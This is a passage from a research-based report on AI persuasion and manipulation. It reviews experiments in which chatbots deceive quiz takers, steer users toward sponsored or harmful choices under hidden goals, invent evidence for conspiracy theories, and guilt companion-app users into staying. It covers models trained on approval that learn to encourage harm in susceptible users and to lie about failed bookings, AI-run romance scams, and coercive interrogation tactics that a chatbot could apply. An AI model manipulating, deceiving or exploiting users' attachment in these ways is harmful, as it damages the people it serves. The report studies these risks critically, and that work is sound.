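| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it was deceiving people than when it was helping them. The lead shrank by about a point with each quiz question, mostly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. They did not become warier of human persuaders in the same way. People can evidently learn to distrust a deceptive chatbot if they know enough to catch it, but someone taking advice about an unfamiliar illness or investment might not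 notice the deception.

Newer models have beaten much stronger opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues, research them in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. After eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

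The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

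The chatbot's advantage therefore seems to come more from how much it writes than from charm or psychological insight, so limiting how much it can write would weaken that advantage. But the canvassers and debaters were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might have been harder to outperform.

### From opinions to actions

A conversation can persuade someone without leading them to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after talking to a chatbot (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). The signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

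The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures. Instructing a chatbot to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An operator who wants action may therefore get more from finding and prompting people who half agree than from winning over opponents.

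Chatbots can also persuade people to donate small sums. In the contest with human experts, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Chatbots with hidden goals

In most of these conversations the chatbot argued openly for its side, even if people did not know why. But customers expect a shopping assistant to look for what suits them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to keep. They secretly chose a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored titles.

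When a search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, which is close to chance. A chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally raised that share only slightly. Chatbots instructed to persuade got 61.2 per cent of people to choose one. Fewer than a quarter of those people reported noticing any bias. Warning participants in advance and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference, and 55.5 per cent still chose one.

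Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions cut the figure to 40.7 per cent, roughly halving the effect above chance, but only 14.6 per cent of people then noticed any bias. An operator therefore has to give up some influence to be less obvious. The experiment did little harm, since participants could take a $1 bonus instead of the book, and most who kept the book stood by that choice after learning about the sponsorship.

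In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could steer people toward choices that would be bad for them. Their 233 participants imagined having a problem, such as choosing a weight-loss medication or coping with criticism at work. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to a version of GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral version was instructed to serve the user. A manipulative version had one of the harmful options as a hidden target, and its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the person to that option and none if the person chose the good one.

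In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the manipulative version and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. The gap was also large in the financial scenarios, but the paper reports it differently in the abstract (62.3 against 35.8 per cent) and the results (61.4 against 28.3 per cent). A third version, which also had a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature, was no more effective than the manipulative one. Dana's manager would need only a goal and a model, not any knowledge of psychology.

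More than 86 per cent of people who talked to the manipulative version called it helpful. But the choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by going along with the chatbot. People spending their own money might be more careful.

### How often a model tries to manipulate, and how often it succeeds

These figures all measure the chatbot's success, not how often it used unfair means, and a high success rate can come from good arguments. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured success and manipulation separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They call a model's rate of manipulative replies its propensity, and its success in changing beliefs or behaviour its efficacy. Google also used the work in its published risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, the model they tested.

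The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive them. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments. In the policy conversations, another AI model checked every Gemini reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency.

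At least one of the tactics was found in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the version given only a goal. Both versions still influenced people's views on policy about equally, and more than the cards did. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

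Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to adopt Gemini's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting. But they suggest that the number of manipulative replies is a poor predictor of how many people a chatbot will influence. Manipulative replies are still worth counting, because trying to frighten someone out of thinking clearly wrongs them even when it fails.

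### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. The result was hopeful because the chatbot persuaded people by answering their own evidence with facts. But it left open whether a chatbot could use the same method to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

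Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told a chatbot to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The ordinary version gave similar results. One participant was 49 per cent confident at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99 per cent confident after GPT-4o gave them invented evidence.

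Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments reduced the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. Setting out true facts sometimes led the chatbot to argue against the theory it was supposed to support. But it could still mislead people without saying anything false, by stressing suspicious details and leaving out the context. A malicious operator would have no reason to include such an instruction, so the provider would have to build it in.

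In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Their behaviour differed sharply when the instructions were to promote the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
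| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Of the three models that usually followed their instructions, the one that made the fewest false claims changed people's minds the most. This may be chance, since there were only three models, but it fits the earlier finding that false claims persuade no better than true ones.

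A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage. Participants then believed the theories less than they had at the start, and the belief of the participant worried about chemicals from aircraft fell to 10 per cent. But the researchers admitted the deception and corrected it straight away. People misled by a real operator would have to find out some other way, perhaps long afterwards.

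### Small, short-lived or dependent on a captive audience?

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to ordinary life. People may give way mainly on matters they care little about. In the debates about school uniforms and similar questions, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest, although the sample was small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools comparisons with human persuaders, found that results varied widely and depended largely on context. Researchers also cannot ethically test whether a chatbot could talk someone out of their savings, so they use £1 bonuses and imaginary supplements instead.

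Effects of around 10 points are large by the standards of political campaigning. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a paper on medical chatbots, cites experiments in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Averages also conceal large changes in individuals. Among people who at first opposed the position the AI was defending against the human experts, 48 per cent supported it afterwards.

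The effects fade over time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up with participants five to ten months after the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This is reassuring about a single conversation held long before an election, but less so about a purchase, a signature or a disclosure, which an operator needs to obtain only once. A chatbot that talks to someone every day could also renew its influence, though the experiments did not test this.

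The most serious objection is that the participants were paid for their attention. Conversations with the AI in the expert contest typically lasted about 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot without being paid. Hackenburg and his co-authors accept this, and suggest that getting people to engage may be harder than persuading them once they do. Participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have left with their fee after two, but they had still signed up for a study.

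Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this problem by not telling people about the experiment. For about four months, until March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts had invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human ones.

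The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it ended, made it public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that the comments broke the forum's rules on bots and undisclosed AI, and that people had discussed painful subjects with someone who did not exist. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, and that the public needed to know about the danger. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

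The moderators had the stronger argument. The danger was real, but the researchers demonstrated it by creating a small instance of it, and their evidence was poor. Without a published paper, outsiders cannot check the comparison with human comments. The invented identities make it hard to tell whether the arguments or the false life stories persuaded people. The forum's members were also not a typical audience, since they had asked strangers to change their minds.

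Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle for operators who already have an audience. A shopping assistant talks to people who came to buy something. A companion chatbot talks to people who want its company, and it may also use emotional appeals to keep them from leaving. Dana opens her employer's wellbeing chatbot because she can't sleep. A prisoner whose jailer supplies the chatbot can't walk away, so the experiments may understate how long a conversation could last in that setting.

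## How emotional attachment to a chatbot becomes a means of pressure

Some people talk to a chatbot mainly because they like its company. Companion chatbots such as Replika are designed for a continuing personal or emotional relationship with the user, but people also grow attached to general-purpose products. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT.

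Once a user is attached to a chatbot, its operator can use the threat of losing it as pressure. Suppose Dana has talked to the wellbeing chatbot every night for three months and has stopped ringing her sister, because the chatbot will discuss the subject for as long as she likes. When she avoids a question about the safety records, the chatbot could act hurt, hint that their talks may have to end, or remind her how much it has done for her. These appeals to guilt, fear of loss and loyalty would probably have failed in the first week, when she could easily have closed the app.

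Losing phone calls with family matters as much as becoming attached to the chatbot. If the chatbot hints that their conversations may end, a user who can still call a sister has an acceptable alternative to giving in. Without such an alternative, the same hint comes much closer to coercion.

No experiment described here follows people through all of these steps. Researchers have studied the steps separately, and know most about the early ones.

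### From regular use to reliance

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a month-long randomised trial with the adults they had surveyed. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal calculations of a Llama model. The more of the pattern they added, the more the model joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting the pattern made the model cold and formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics.

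People enjoyed the warmer versions less over time. In the first session they rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet over the month they reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points more than with the colder versions), and this sadness grew. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking" and compare it with heavy phone use and, in severe cases, gambling.

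About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also personal, there was one additional person for every 11. The warmest version produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, so an operator gains little by making a chatbot extremely warm.

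The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the chatbot more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, while the warmer versions raised scores by only 2.7 points. The measure included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice.

Some people rely on a chatbot so heavily that they let it make their decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without exposing users' raw messages. In one group of conversations, users gave the chatbot titles such as "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions about money, relationships and daily routines. The severe problems the researchers looked for were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting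 the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user.

There is less evidence that chatbots cause people to lose outside contacts. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes users who first turned to a chatbot to manage ordinary discomfort, then used it to go over conversations they'd had with partners and therapists. It argues that a listener who is always available and needs nothing in return can gradually displace friends and professional care. One man who had built himself a chatbot romantic partner described his feelings this way: "I know you're not real, but I really, really wish you were here."

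Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on loneliness or social connection. Participants used it for ten minutes a day, which left time for friends, so the result may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours. People may also turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. Someone who wants leverage over a user can exploit that isolation equally well whether or not the chatbot caused it.

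### What companion apps say when users try to leave

The end of a conversation is a good place to look for pressure, because the user wants to leave and the company may profit if they stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent included a farewell, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

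The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and counted those that used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai, 13.5 for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellbeing app.

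The study's headline figure of 37.4 per cent covers the first five apps (374 of 1,000 farewells). Including Flourish lowers the rate to about 31 per cent. The figures also reflect how the apps respond to new users, because each conversation was short and started afresh.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built a chatbot and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes, then send it a farewell. It replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

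| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages people sent afterwards (average) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Acting as if the user may not leave | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
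| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics. The experiments left out a sixth tactic, carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye, which was rare in the apps.

All five messages kept people talking for longer. The paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the most effective one, the hint that they would miss something, but it is relative to a very small baseline. People stayed for an average of 98 seconds after the hint and 16 seconds after an ordinary goodbye. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, even when the chatbot pretended to hold them back.

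Curiosity explained why the hint worked, while anger made people send more messages after every tactic, often to tell the chatbot off. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. But participants had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes and owed it nothing, so this doesn't show that guilt is harmless. Another experiment found no difference between people who had chatted for five minutes and for fifteen, but neither is long enough to form a bond. How well guilt works on someone who has used a chatbot for three months, like Dana, remains untested.

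The needy and controlling messages provoked the strongest backlash. People were also more inclined to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. Some participants in the earlier experiment complained on Reddit, comparing the chatbot to possessive former partners. The hint about missing something held people longest and caused no measurable backlash, so a company that relied on complaints to spot manipulation would overlook the most effective form. The lack of backlash may partly reflect the comparison used, because the ordinary goodbye in the backlash experiment was deliberately curt. The hint might have looked worse beside a friendly farewell.

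The audit does not show whether anyone at these companies wanted the messages. An operator can deliberately write pressure into the system prompt, but a model might also imitate clingy characters from fiction, follow a persona that another user wrote, or learn the behaviour in training. Most of the apps earn more when people stay longer, so their makers have little reason to look for the cause. Flourish's clean record suggests that these companies could prevent the behaviour, and a company that measures it and does not remove it has chosen to allow it.

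### How training for approval can produce pressure

To train a model for approval, a developer has it write replies, scores each one by whether people approve of it or keep talking, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score does not record why people approved, so a reply that flattered someone can score as high as one that solved their problem.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on approval ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or violence, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it began encouraging the harmful behaviour.

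The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It learned to treat the two groups differently because it was scored on approval, and this scored highest. It did so even when the background details did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

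Attempts to fix the problem worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, although they improved its scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned instead to talk customers out of booking. The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify such people if they exist, but not how common they are.

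Meta trained 15 successive models for the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement was the explicit goal. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the main score came from paid reviewers, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes also helped to select training examples. In week-long tests, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent among people who used the characters at all.

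More engagement may only mean better conversation. Meta also made its models less preachy and less likely to refuse harmless requests, and screened them for safety. But the measures of reply quality that Nie and colleagues list cover tone, formatting, refusals and instruction-following, so they would not show whether users were becoming dependent. One version also showed how a model can exploit its scoring, since the model that predicted users' preferences scored it highly while real users engaged with it slightly less deeply than before.

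Sharma and colleagues found that real users can also approve of replies that may not be good for them. Conversations in which Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received a higher than usual share of thumbs-up ratings. Some people who sent personal messages Claude had written for them later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The higher share of positive ratings may partly reflect which users leave ratings, and some people may sincerely want to be told what to do.

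*Position* (2026) argues that single-session ratings reward agreement and immediate comfort because nobody measures how the user is doing months later. Kirk and colleagues' results support this, since warm chatbots had their greatest advantage in the first session. Harm can also occur without any operator intending it. *Position* cites a user whose late-night chat turned into days of continuous engagement, while the chatbot kept reinforcing a sense of urgency and the user's sleep and eating deteriorated.

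These studies show that companies train models on the kind of signal that led the simulated therapy chatbot to single out susceptible users, but none found a commercial model that had learned to do this.

### When a model's own replies stay in view

A chatbot may also become more possessive during a conversation. Its earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so affectionate replies may lead to more affection even when the user needs to hear something else. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When support becomes dependence*, tested this in August 2026 on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

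The researchers wrote 12 four-message scripts in which a fictitious user moved from ordinary requests for support to rejecting other people's help or handing over decisions. They gave each system every script twice, once as a normal conversation and once with a new chat for each turn that included all of the user's messages so far but none of the system's replies. Two raters scored the resulting 288 responses without knowing which system had written them.

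The chatbots explicitly reinforced dependency, for example by returning a user's declaration of exclusive attachment, in 9.7 per cent of responses without the earlier replies and 18.1 per cent with them. The rate was 2.8 per cent either way at the first message, but by the fourth it was 19.4 per cent without the replies and 36.1 per cent with them. It rose for all three systems, and rose most in scripts about emotional dependency, from 13.9 to 27.8 per cent. The share of responses that clearly supported the user's ties to other people fell from 73.6 to 63.2 per cent.

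Wei and colleagues tested whether the gap widened from one message to the next for three outcomes: reinforcing dependency, respecting the user's judgement and supporting human contact. Only the result for human contact stayed statistically significant after correction for running three tests, while the other two narrowly missed the usual threshold. Each message was more extreme than the last, so the design can't separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of a needier user. A model may also respond differently to four messages pasted into a new chat than to a live conversation.

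The study had no human users, so it did not measure whether such replies make anyone more dependent. Its results suggest that testing a chatbot with single messages will miss some of its worst behaviour.

### Romance scams run with AI

Romance scams depend on the victim's emotional attachment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, mostly in South-East Asia, and five scam victims. Many of the workers had been trafficked, held in guarded compounds and threatened with violence if they missed their quotas.

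The scams have three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and pick out those who seem to have money and be open to manipulation, for instance because they are lonely. Next, they move these people to a private messaging app and spend weeks or months building trust, often with a romantic persona. Finally, senior staff take over and steer the victim into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of text conversation.

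All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and that bosses did not trust software with the final stage.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could handle the middle stage. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing errors and delays and started conversations on its own. The relationships stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

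Volunteers trusted the AI partner more than the human one, especially emotionally, but did not find it significantly more reliable. They complied with the AI's request in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for the human partner. The sample was small, so these percentages represent about ten volunteers and four. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game, which may explain some of the gap. The human partner, an employee with six hours' training, was also a poor substitute for an experienced scammer who fears a beating.

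The finding about trust is more convincing than the one about compliance, and attention probably explains much of that trust. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI partner, and one called its company "almost addictive". A volunteer who had suspected that the partner was an AI accepted its denial, and said "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real" after learning the truth.

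AI companies' reports show a gradual move towards automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described accounts, apparently linked to Cambodia, that translated and wrote comments for a romance-baiting network. Later that year, Anthropic's *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat* (2025) described a Telegram bot for romance scams that had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" for writing emotionally intelligent messages. The bot helped non-native English speakers win the trust of victims in the United States, Japan and Korea.

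OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that criminals were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network that had gone further. It ran a fake dating agency from Cambodia, aimed at young Indonesian men, using both an automated chatbot and staff who operated ChatGPT manually.

The July report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), covers another Cambodian network, which ran romance scams alongside investment, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. Its members used ChatGPT to invent personas and translate conversations. *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found signs of forced labour. People were therefore still doing much of the work. But companies can report only the accounts they catch, which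 would not include those of a gang running a freely available model on its own computers.

### Relief, and attachment that does no harm

Many people feel better after talking to a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative farewells, had earlier found that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were in a slightly better mood after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, though the benefit shrank over the weeks. Someone awake at three in the morning with no therapist available may have no one else to talk to.

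The trial found that warmth had no lasting effect on wellbeing, good or bad. Participants who discussed personal troubles ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm. The comparison with people who talked to it once was not randomised, and averages from the general population could hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

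It is also normal to want to return to something enjoyable. The largest group in the trial, 45 per cent, grew to like the chatbot more as they wanted it more, which is how people usually become fond of a friend or a hobby. A chatbot should cause concern if it resists a goodbye, discourages other relationships or makes its company conditional on an answer. Making every chatbot cold would deprive happy users of comfort and do little to stop Dana's employer, because people who told even a plain-spoken chatbot their troubles came to rely on it.

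## How coercive questioning works, and which parts a machine can carry out

Emotional attachment takes weeks to build, and interrogators rarely have that long. Police and intelligence officers instead control where a person is, how long the questioning lasts and what happens afterwards. Some of their methods consist entirely of words, which a chatbot can produce, while others require physically confining the person.

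### Asking for an account and demanding a confession

In an information-gathering interview, the interviewer tries to find out what happened by asking open questions, listening to the whole account and checking it against other evidence. In an accusatory interrogation, the interrogator already believes the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession. An interviewer from Dana's company using the first method would ask her to describe who handled the safety records in the week they leaked. An interrogator using the second would tell her that the company knows she leaked them and only wants to understand why.

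The Reid technique, which John Reid developed with Fred Inbau in the 1940s, is the most influential accusatory method in the United States. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The investigator first asks 15 to 20 questions that are supposed to show whether the suspect is lying. If the investigator decides the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows in a private room. The investigator declares the suspect guilty, cuts off denials and presents evidence, which may be invented, while also offering sympathy and excuses for the crime. Eventually the investigator offers two explanations, one shameful and one forgivable, both of which admit guilt. When the suspect accepts one, the investigator tries to turn the admission into a full story.

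Before these methods spread, American police routinely used the "third degree", which included beatings, long isolation, threats, and deprivation of food and sleep. In 1936 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of three Black men who had confessed after beatings, and police departments turned towards psychological pressure. Physical methods became rarer but did not disappear. After 11 September 2001, the CIA used sleep deprivation, stress positions and waterboarding.

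### How innocent people come to confess

Psychological pressure can also produce false confessions. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of more than 3,600 people cleared since 1989, reports that 13 per cent of them had confessed. False confessions, by the person cleared or a co-defendant, contributed to nearly 30 per cent of the convictions overturned by DNA evidence. A newer European registry puts the figure at 37 per cent of 136 cases. None of these figures shows how often innocent suspects confess, because the registries leave out people whom police released before trial and people whose innocence nobody has proved.

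An earlier review by Kassin and some of the same colleagues, *Police-induced confessions* (2010), identified long interrogations, false evidence and minimisation (playing down the seriousness of the crime) as risks. The update has much more evidence on each.

Isolation cuts suspects off from friends and family when support would help most. In a survey, 631 North American investigators estimated that a typical interrogation lasted 1.6 hours. A study of 125 proven false confessions found an average of 16.3 hours in the 47 cases with recorded times. This difference does not prove that length causes false confessions, because police may persist longer in murder cases and an innocent person has nothing to admit in the first hour. But people under stress tend to put immediate relief ahead of distant consequences, and suspects have confessed falsely to sleep, make a phone call or go home.

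Fatigue makes people more suggestible and less able to foresee consequences. In a 2016 experiment, participants kept awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession in the morning than those who had slept.

Repeating a question adds pressure because it implies that the last answer was wrong. Gisli Gudjonsson devised a test that measures how far people change their answers after being told they made mistakes. People who change their answers most tend to be anxious or have low self-esteem. A pooled analysis has linked suggestibility, which the test measures, to false confessions.

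Exaggerated or invented evidence can make denial seem pointless. In a 1996 experiment, researchers falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Without a witness, 48 per cent signed a confession. When someone working with the researchers claimed to have seen them do it, 94 per cent signed, and some came to believe they were responsible. In a real case, a detective told 17-year-old Marty Tankleff that his father had woken in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father had never regained consciousness. Tankleff confessed, and it took him 18 years to clear his name.

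Minimisation offers the suspect an easier way to admit guilt, for example by blaming the victim or calling the crime an accident. American courts generally reject confessions that police obtain by promising leniency, but minimisation can suggest leniency without promising it. In one set of experiments, people read versions of a murder suspect's interrogation. Those who read that the detective blamed the victim expected the suspect to get a lighter sentence, much as if the detective had promised one. Inbau and his co-authors reply that suspects who infer leniency are engaging in wishful thinking, but that doesn't explain why readers with nothing to gain inferred it too.

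In a 2023 meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite, the odds of a false confession were 4.34 times as high with false evidence, and 4 times as high with minimisation, as with information-gathering. Odds are the number of people who confess divided by the number who don't. If 10 in every 100 innocent people confessed during an information-gathering interview, these ratios would mean that about 33 confessed with false evidence and 31 with minimisation.

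The experiments are weak evidence about real interrogations because a student who admits to crashing a computer does not face prison. Higher stakes might make innocent people resist harder. But real interrogations also last far longer and frighten people far more, and the exonerations show that some innocent people confess even to murder.

### The PEACE model

Police in England and Wales moved away from accusatory methods after a series of wrongful convictions. In 1972 three London boys confessed to arson, and two of them also confessed to murder. An appeal court later quashed their convictions. Rules that took effect in 1986 required police to record interviews and allow detained suspects eight hours of continuous rest in every 24, but officers still mostly sought confessions. Further miscarriages of justice, including those of the Guildford Four and Birmingham Six, led to a national training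 programme called PEACE in 1992.

The letters stand for the stages of an interview: preparation and planning, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluate. The interviewer plans what to find out, explains the purpose, obtains an account and tests it, ends the conversation properly, and then assesses what the interview produced. Interviewers may persist with a question and need not accept the first answer. In related methods, they hold back some evidence until the suspect has given an account, then ask about any contradictions.

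Kassin and colleagues conclude that methods based on rapport and open questions obtain more information than accusatory tactics, and a better ratio of true to false confessions. Accusatory tactics can also increase true confessions, which helps to explain why investigators value them. In an experiment on cheating, minimisation made guilty students more likely to confess, but it increased false confessions even more. Confessions obtained this way are less reliable, so getting more of them does little to help an investigator who doesn't know who is guilty.

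Language models are good at asking open questions, following up attentively and comparing answers with earlier statements, so an information-gathering interview may be easier to automate than an interrogation. But rapport does not guarantee fair treatment. A 2022 study found that minimisation was particularly effective at producing confessions when the interviewer had built rapport first. Dana's chatbot already has that rapport, and her manager could have it suggest that leaking the records was understandable.

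### Analiza, the CIA's automated interrogator

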